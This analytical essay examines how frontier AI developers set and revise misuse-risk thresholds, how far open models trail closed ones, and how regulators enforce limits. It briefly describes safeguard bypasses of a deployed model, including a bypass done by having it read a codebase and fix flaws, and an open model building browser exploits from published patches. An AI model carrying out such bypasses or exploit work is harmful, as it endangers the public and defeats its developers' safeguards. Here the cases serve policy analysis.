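*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends against comparing a frontier model with every other available model, because many models that can cause significant harm are already available without sufficient safeguards. It warns that such comparisons could lead developers to accept progressively more dangerous models. This is a good reason not to make the comparison the only limit. But a developer that ignores models attackers already have will overestimate how much harm it can prevent by withholding its own. It can include those models when estimating the effect of a release and still check total risk against a separate limit.

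Models that competitors are expected to release are harder to account for. Suppose developers A and B have similar unpublished models, either of which would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.3 points. Each expects the other to publish, concludes that its own release will add no risk, and publishes. Both predictions come true, but the risk has risen by 0.3 points, which the developers could have avoided if both had held back. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models could lead each company to behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. It seems best to compare a release only with models that people can already get, and to use predictions about competitors only to judge how long a delay would remain useful.

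### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer that withholds a leading model's weights keeps that model's abilities out of open models until somebody else publishes an equivalent open model. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reports that in October 2026 the top open model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined measure of cyber ability. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in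 May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private data but only four to six months on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, so a developer that looked only at CyberGym would miss the lag.

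Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. AISI cautions that its July results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI tested only hacking, so its figures can't be used for biology.

A short lag weakens the case for withholding a model because withholding it prevents less harm before others catch up. If a model would add 700 expected deaths a year, withholding it prevents about 175 if an open equivalent arrives after three months, but about 1,400 if it arrives after two years. The lag also determines how much time defenders have to prepare. In the earlier example, where defenders take six months on average to deploy a new model, they have a 49% chance of finishing in time with a four-month lag and an 81% chance with a ten-month lag.

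Defenders can't always use that time well. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Papadatos as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

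With a short lag, though, the public also waits less time for the benefits of an open model. If the harms and benefits both build up at a steady rate, a shorter delay reduces them in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. A short lag most weakens the case for withholding a model when the drawbacks of withholding it don't shrink with the delay, for example when users switch permanently to a less careful company's model.

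The lag between open and closed models is also the wrong measure for some decisions. When a company is about to publish the best open model, but one still weaker than the best closed models, the relevant measure is how soon another company will publish an equally good open model. That could take only weeks, as it did after gpt-oss. The lag depends partly on what developers decide. A company that publishes a leading model because the lag is short shortens it further, which gives the next company a stronger reason to do the same.

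### Fixed dates, budgets and separate comparisons

The main ways to stop total risk from growing lead to different decisions. Suppose open models have added 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster since 2023, and a developer thinks society should accept at most 0.2. The developer has two models ready. Model X matches the best existing open model and adds no risk, while model Y would add 0.04 percentage points.

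| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 points above existing models | Publish | Publish |
| At most 0.2 points above the tools of 2023 | Withhold | Withhold |
| No further additions once the total has reached 0.2 points | Publish | Withhold |

The cumulative budget in the last row seems to work best. It prevents further growth in total risk without withholding a model whose release would add none. A baseline fixed at a date is too strict with model X, but it is still useful for reporting the trend alongside the effect of each release. For example, a developer that published model Y could state that the model added 0.04 points to the existing risk and brought the total increase since 2023 to 0.29.

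A budget is harder to run than this example suggests because errors in the estimates also accumulate. If twelve estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.10 points, or half the budget. If every estimate is 0.02 points too low, the total is 0.24 points too low, more than the whole budget. A developer should therefore re-estimate the total from time to time instead of only adding up past estimates. Tse and colleagues recommend a periodic review of whether cumulative trends in ability have changed the appropriate threshold.

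Someone also has to divide the risk budget among developers. If they share 0.2 points on a first-come, first-served basis, each has a reason to rush its release. If each gets its own 0.1 points, the total grows whenever a new developer joins. The remaining budget can also grow as society becomes safer. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in the threshold, so an ability that is too dangerous now may be acceptable later. If better screening of DNA orders cut the added risk from 0.25 to 0.15 points, developers could add another 0.05 before reaching the 0.2-point limit.

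Comparing a release separately with open and closed models makes a developer less likely to assume that attackers can already use everything a closed model can do. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both, and DeepSeek's three levels depend on both. But both baselines change as companies release new models, so total risk can still grow. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive checks for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and only light checks for one well below them. The same model could therefore need intensive checks this year and only light ones next year, even though it would be just as dangerous.

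### Competitor clauses and shared limits

Some policies let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. Microsoft's framework included open-weight models in the comparison. Amazon's used "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Google DeepMind no longer said it might follow its framework only if others adopted similar rules, but it could still adjust its security if public models with similar abilities had weaker protection.

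A company that uses such a clause has to judge whether the other model is as capable as its own, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three judgements are difficult. A competitor may exaggerate its model's abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret, which would make the clause seem to apply when it doesn't. They also warn that one company releasing a model with weak safeguards could lead many others to lower theirs at once. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

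The clauses also give companies a reason to understate the risk they add. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if Anthropic had kept its old promise to pause and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had a "perverse incentive" to argue that the risk it added was small, even when it wasn't. The same incentive exists wherever a company can avoid an expensive safeguard by producing a low estimate of its marginal risk.

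Exceptions can also widen over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them, whereas under the 2026 policy it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them on the conditions in Appendix A. They still prefer the new policy because it describes more honestly what the company will do.

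A shared limit would remove much of developers' excuse for these clauses. If A and B shared a budget of 0.2 points and each trusted the other to keep to it, neither could argue that its restraint was pointless. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which makes an agreement easier to reach. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. This would discourage companies from falling below the others, but it wouldn't cap the total risk, and the standard could still fall if a careless new competitor counted toward it.

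An agreement would work better if it set a limit on total risk in advance and described what its members would do if an outsider's release reached that limit. They couldn't recall the outsider's weights, but they could refuse to add to the risk and help pay for defences that reduce it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers prepare to lower the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That preparation has to start early, since a hospital can take a year to install updates and open models have recently caught up with closed models in about six months.

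## Have developers' decisions stayed consistent as estimated risk rose?

Developers have mostly been consistent about access to their models, but less so about their written rules. As estimates of misuse risk rose between 2023 and 2026, the large American companies generally delayed releases, added filters or kept weights private. Over the same years, Anthropic loosened several of its rules, sometimes shortly before they would have become burdensome.

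A change to the rule itself is the hardest to judge. It deserves more suspicion if the old rule was about to block something the company wanted to do.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's policy, so changes to that policy matter beyond the company.

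In October 2024, Anthropic widened the competitor exception to its promise to pause, in a footnote quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The original exception required an extreme emergency, which would be rare, but the new one could apply if a competitor had weaker safeguards, which is common. From then on, the promise depended on how other companies behaved, although many readers still took it to be unconditional.

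The October 2024 revision also removed a numerical safety margin. The first policy had called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level, measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a poor reason to drop it, because a margin matters most when tests are unreliable. The new rule was vaguer but stricter in one respect, because Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests and now had to show that each model was far enough below the threshold. This requirement led it to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before it was sure that the model was dangerous.

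Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule, requiring a full round of tests after six months of improvements to a trained model instead of three. It said the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change after admitting that it had finished one round three days late.

The timing of another change is harder to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time and also narrowed their security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that hold the model weights.

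Anthropic said its main worry about weapons was that many people would use an unguarded model. It thought a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to cause this than theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights anyway. But one thief could post the weights for everyone, so the number of possible thieves doesn't reliably indicate the number of eventual users. Anthropic may have believed its argument, or it may have been unable to meet the wider standard in time. The public record fits both explanations.

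The 2025 policy still set strict consequences if Anthropic fell short. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

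In the same policy, Anthropic warned that passing the required tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model if the company released its weights, because users could train the safeguards away. In practice, this came close to a rule against releasing the weights of any model above the threshold.

### The end of the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed language implying it would pause whenever it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Its main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development.

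Anthropic also described how its original plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, tests would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade governments and competitors to act. It had also hoped that governments would help with protections that no company could build alone. Instead, the tests gave ambiguous results, and American politics turned against regulation. The strongest protections also could not yet be achieved, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the top level of its security scale is "currently not possible".

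None of these reasons is a lower estimate of the risk. Even the point about security doesn't show that the promise was impossible to keep, because a developer that can't protect a model can decide not to train it, and the promise was made for that case. Anthropic replies that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which is a judgement about its competitors. The February revision was therefore a change of rule, and Anthropic presented it as one.

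In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule openly and before the rule had forced a pause. The old policy left the higher safety levels largely undefined. Anthropic says it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic may have known how capable its next models were when it rewrote the rules for them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company first had its Mythos-class models in February.

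Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at GovAI, at first reacted badly to the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a launch without adequate protections would have damaged the company's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt a report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified the launch. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they worry other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

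They came to see the new policy more favourably after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and Anthropic kept its existing protections in place. Its new Risk Reports also explain why it went ahead with its models, and no other leading company explained this in a structured way.

Williams and Freund's most persuasive remaining criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more while giving competitors almost no advantage. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, for example, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. The collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left these promises out. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that sees collective action as the main problem should campaign harder for regulation.

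### Four months of limited access to Mythos

Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the policy had listed hacking as an ability under assessment but set no formal threshold for it, and the February revision removed it from the list without explanation. Two months later, in one of its most cautious release decisions, Anthropic limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

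According to Amodei, only a small group working on cyber defence could use the Mythos-class models until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimates that the wait probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His account isn't neutral, because he was answering a critic with a list of nine costly decisions that he had selected himself. The dates are still informative, because a company that cared only about revenue would not normally leave its best model unsold for four months.

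The Financial Times suggested that a shortage of computing capacity could also explain the delay. Under either explanation, Anthropic would release the model more widely once the obstacle was gone. The June launch gives some support to the safety explanation, because Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters so strict that they blocked any question about biology. A company waiting only for more computers would have had little reason to annoy its new customers this way. This support is limited, however, because the stated reason for the delay was hacking, not biology.

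The June release widened access to a very capable hacking model from a few partners to everyone. Whether this was consistent with withholding the model from general release in April depends on how well the new safeguards worked. Suppose a general release without filters would have added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and the new filters stopped 90% of that. The remaining added risk would be 0.05 points, so a developer with a limit of 0.1 points could withhold the model in April and release it in June under the same rule.

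Evidence on how well the real filters work is mixed. Anthropic's own researchers reported that attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models, but skilled users found ways around Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. The change in safeguards is a legitimate reason for the wider release, but outsiders can't confirm that the improvement was large enough.

The baseline had also changed by autumn. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at building exploits. That reduces the harm Anthropic can prevent by restricting a model of that level. But GLM-5.3 can't justify the June decision, because Z.ai didn't publish it until August.

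### The biology threshold that changed in May

On May 26, 2026, shortly before the June launch, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It said the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". Compared with the old version, one part is stricter and another is probably looser.

| | February 2026 | After the May revision |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model must help | Significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Replace one of the rare leading specialists for a well-funded team |
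| How bad the result could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |

The lower level of harm makes the threshold easier to cross. But a model can significantly help a team long before it can replace a leading specialist, so the new test of ability is probably harder to meet.

The revision may have decided the result for Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold while accepting that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description is close to the wording of the old February test. Mythos 5 might still have stayed below the threshold under that test, which also required the help to lead to something far worse than COVID-19.

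One innocent explanation is that "significantly help" is vague, while the need for a rare specialist is a more concrete obstacle that testers can examine. Anthropic also had less reason to avoid this threshold than under the old policy, because crossing it no longer risked triggering a pause and Anthropic had already added protections for Mythos 5.

Readers can't tell from what Anthropic has published whether it made the May revision to improve the wording or because the change was convenient. For a year or so after any revision, the company could also judge each new model against the previous wording. If both versions led to the same decision, the timing of the revision would make no practical difference.

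### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken, including three delays.

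The decision that concerns misuse is a pause in general releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Anthropic had found that these filters didn't meet the standard it thought more capable models needed, so it had delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes the pause as still in effect.

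Anthropic had separately limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The third delay, which some coverage confused with the first, was to training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

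A consistent policy would require the pause in releases. A developer whose models keep improving has to improve its filters to keep the residual risk from rising. In the earlier example, filters that stop 90% of the harm reduce an added risk of 0.5 points to 0.05. If the next model would add 0.8 points without filters, the same filters would leave 0.08. They would have to stop about 94% of the harm to keep the residual risk at 0.05.

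Anthropic's current policy didn't require this. It firmly commits the company to keeping its protections against known weapons at least as strong as they are, and the existing filters would have met that commitment. In November, Anthropic chose to do something close to what its 2025 policy would have required, which was to restrict a model above the threshold until the company could show that the filters were good enough.

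That fits the February revision, which removed the promise to pause but not the option. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause even where the policy didn't commit it to. But the November delays weaken the argument for dropping the promise. Amodei called six weeks of lost training time substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic can accept such a delay without assurances from its competitors, it could probably have committed in advance to delays of a few weeks.

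Outsiders also can't check the decision, because the announcement's passage about classifiers doesn't name the delayed models, the kind of misuse, the standard or the test that the classifiers failed. Anthropic had made Fable 5.2 available to everyone that same month, and readers can't tell whether the pause began after that launch. Anthropic should publish the standard before it resumes general releases, because otherwise it could say that the classifiers meet the standard however they perform.

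It is also unclear how much the delays hurt Anthropic. According to ABC News, its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delays to do the company much harm.

Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether, but he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic adopted much the same rule for itself in 2023, and the law would extend it to every developer. His proposal also partly answers the complaint by Williams and Freund that the company wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation.

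Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no single pattern in Anthropic's behaviour. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. The record since 2023 supports this view. Anthropic chose to be more cautious than its rules required with Mythos and the November releases, but nobody can count on a company to keep doing so voluntarily.

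### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI's release decisions look inconsistent if they are judged by each model's total danger, because the company widened access as the risk rose. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for months, and it kept the weights of its later flagship models private. Then in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss, which was far more capable than GPT-2.

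The best explanation for the change is the baseline, meaning the risk from models already available. By 2025, people could already download strong models from DeepSeek and others, and OpenAI's worst-case test suggested that gpt-oss would add little to that risk. OpenAI had no comparable set of open models to cite in 2019.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which it considered less dangerous, but not those of GPT-5, whose main reasoning model it treated as High risk in biology. This is reasonably good evidence that the risk estimates affected its decisions, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. If it had published the weights of a stronger model than gpt-oss under the same framework, with no new evidence and no change in other companies' models, that would have been a much clearer sign that its limit on acceptable risk was moving.

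OpenAI judged that even the modified version of gpt-oss fell short of its framework's High level, so it didn't need the framework's competitor clause to publish the model. The comparison with other open models still influenced the decision, which shows that a marginal-risk argument can affect a release even when the company doesn't invoke its formal exception.

In April 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview, a fairly similar model, to partners. Epoch AI estimates that the newer version of Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Each company may have been following its own standard. But attackers can choose whichever model is easier to get, so Anthropic's restriction protected the public less than it would have if OpenAI had set a similar limit.

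OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but Lawfare reported in October 2026 that it did so at the US government's request. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's own framework would have led to the same restriction. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is better evidence, because the company announced stronger protections before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level.

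### Meta's move away from open models

Meta went in the opposite direction. It published the weights of its Llama models for years and argued publicly for openness, but in 2025 it gave "novel safety concerns" as a reason for withholding its most capable models. It has since moved from Llama to a new line called Muse.

Meta narrowed access to its models as their abilities rose, so it easily passes the consistency test. But that test was designed to catch companies that release too much, and it can't show whether a restriction was necessary. Meta's framework starts from catastrophic scenarios, but the phrase "novel safety concerns" includes neither a specific scenario nor an estimate of how much risk the model would add.

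Safety and revenue would both have led Meta to withhold its best model, so its decisions about weaker models would be better evidence of its reasons. Suppose the best open model completes 60% of the tasks on a hacking test, and Meta has a model that completes 50% and is no better than the open model in biology. Publishing Meta's model would probably add little misuse risk. Meta's safety explanation would be more believable if it published such models and kept only the stronger ones closed, while revenue would be the more likely reason if it kept them all closed.

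### Moonshot and Tencent

Two Chinese developers have tried to limit hacking risk while continuing to release open-weight models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, said in October 2026 that it aimed not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training.

Moonshot could meet its aim of not extending the absolute frontier and still release a model much more capable than any that attackers can now use freely, because the frontier includes closed models. If the best open model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed one completes 80%, Moonshot could publish a model that completes 79%. Attackers who downloaded it would gain a great deal. The frontier also rises whenever a closed-model company makes progress, so the aim would allow a more dangerous release each year. Open models trail closed ones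 by about six months in hacking, so the aim would seldom stop a release. DeepSeek's policy is stricter on paper, since a model at 79% would need committee approval and an analysis of the red lines.

Moonshot is committed to open models, but it has named a level of hacking ability it doesn't want to exceed. Naming that level is still somewhat useful because, if Moonshot trains a model that beats every closed competitor at hacking, outsiders will be able to see whether it withholds the weights.

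Tencent limited Hy4's training data instead of changing the rule. This is potentially more useful because people who download the weights can't simply switch off a gap in the model's knowledge. But limiting the data doesn't establish what Hy4 can do. A model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming, and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that halving a dataset can have no clear effect.

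An outside test could confirm either company's claim, but only with the right comparison. Testers would need to compare Hy4 with a model that is equally good at general programming but had no such restriction on its data, after further training on hacking material and with the tools that real attackers use. A low score for Hy4 alone would be weak evidence, because it might simply be a weaker model overall. For Moonshot, testers would need to compare each release with the best closed models on finding flaws and on exploiting them separately, since GLM-5.3 led on one such test and trailed on another.

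A company that publishes everything can easily pass the consistency test. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 even though the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor. The company passes because it didn't widen access, but the danger from its published models still rose.

### Whether the changes favour the companies

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules, as we would expect if it revised them only in response to evidence. To tighten them, it added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for state-run weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

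But the changes that made things easier for Anthropic generally affected more immediate obligations, including the testing schedule, the insiders it had to guard against and the pause itself. The new threshold for state programmes, by comparison, concerned abilities its models hadn't reached, and Anthropic removed that version within a year when it rewrote the policy. In July 2026 it also stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to its unredacted Risk Reports, and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees, because it said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The reason is sensible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

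| Decision | Estimate at the time | Rule then in force | What changed | Justified revision or moved limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends its competitor exception and testing schedule, October 2024 | No new estimate of lower risk | 2023 policy, with a promise to pause | Rule | Moved the schedule after missing a deadline, with a plausible reason |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 but excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Couldn't rule out serious help with weapons | 2025 policy | Estimate and rule | Protections justified; record can't settle the exclusion |
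| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Little added risk, even after worst-case fine-tuning | April 2025 framework | Baseline and evidence | Justified by the evidence at the time |
| Meta moves from open Llama models to Muse, 2025–2026 | "Novel safety concerns", without a figure | February 2025 framework | Stated risk, and possibly commercial benefit | Record can't separate safety from revenue |
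| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause, February 2026 | Ambiguous test results | 2025 policy | Rule | Moved the limit openly, before it forced a pause |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Large advance in building exploits | No threshold for hacking | Estimate | More cautious than the rule |
| Anthropic revises its biology threshold, May 2026, then releases Mythos 5 | Below the new threshold, with less confidence than before | Revised policy | Rule | Record can't settle it |
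| Anthropic opens Mythos-class models to the public through Fable 5, June 2026 | High hacking ability, reduced by new filters | No threshold for hacking | Safeguards | Justified if the filters work well enough |
| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Among the stronger models at hacking | April 2025 framework | Government request | Says little about OpenAI's own rule |
| Moonshot states its aim for open weights, October 2026 | Measured against the best models of any kind | New aim | Rule | New limit, but a loose one that rises with closed models |
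| Tencent limits the cybersecurity data for Hy4 | Lower hacking ability intended | No stated numerical limit | Safeguards | Depends on outside tests after fine-tuning |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | Filters too weak for more capable models | Commitment to maintain existing protections | Estimate of the safeguards | More cautious than the rule, but with an unstated standard |

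## Who besides the developer can enforce a threshold?

An outsider can check a developer's procedure, its risk estimate or its final decision. US state laws mostly cover procedure, while European law covers all three but lets the developer propose the risk limit. The US government overrode a release decision in June 2026 without publishing a risk estimate or a risk limit.

### The EU's Code of Practice

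The European Union has the strongest legal powers over a release. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

The Code's safety chapter has three provisions that bear directly on thresholds:

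- **Acceptable risk.** For each danger, the developer defines measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explains which levels it will accept. It may release the model only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable.
- **Safety margin.** The developer must leave a margin for improvements in the model after testing, for weaknesses in the tests, and for people who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size.
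- **Comparison with similar models.** A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. It must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think that model's risk unacceptable.

The third provision stops a developer from using a dangerous model published by a careless competitor as its safe reference, which could happen if each release were compared to whatever is already available.

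The main weakness is that the developer chooses the acceptable level and the margin, much as DeepSeek does under its own policy. But a developer that follows the Code has to send its reasoning to the European Commission, which can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. The Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

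The Act exempts many open models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A bigger problem is that, under the Code, a developer can wait until launch to submit its report on a model, and no official has to approve the launch. A recall a month later would work for a hosted model but not for published weights, so the Commission would have to stop a dangerous open release before the weights are published. It has some chance to do so, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold.

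### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

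No California official decides whether a risk is too high. A company that promises to add at most 0.1 percentage points of risk breaks the law if it publishes a model that it thinks adds 0.3, unless it raises its limit to 0.3 first. It must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but by then the weights could already be public.

SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't discount dangerous information just because another company's model also provides it. The law treats publishing weights as deployment, with the same duties as a hosted launch, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than its threshold.

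New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general challenge the release decision itself. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

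Congress could override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws.

### Washington's voluntary tests

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up federal testing of advanced models before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), it was his administration's first direct involvement in such testing. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of hacking ability, which officials use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

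Outsiders can't tell how strict the threshold is. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The tests the order describes also leave out biology.

The framework may not be voluntary in practice. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

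Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review exempts American open-weight models. This seems backwards, because no later order can reverse an open release. The exemption probably does little harm while the best American open models are weaker than the closed ones, but that would change if an American company published a leading model. Tech Policy Press carried a sensible middle position, that banning open models would be a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

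### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

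Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the grounds for the directive. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstrated flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without any bypass. It added that no developer can prevent every such bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new launches.

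This is an argument from marginal risk, and a good one if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Officials published neither their risk estimate nor the limit they applied, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

The government lifted the controls by July 1. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method of bypassing the safeguards. Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 returned at first only to American organisations.

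### Why export controls miss published weights

The June directive worked because Anthropic controlled the servers. The same order would have done nothing about downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

American export law also generally excludes technology and software that someone has published without restrictions. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but exempted open weights. According to Caixin Global (2025), the administration judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the threat. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

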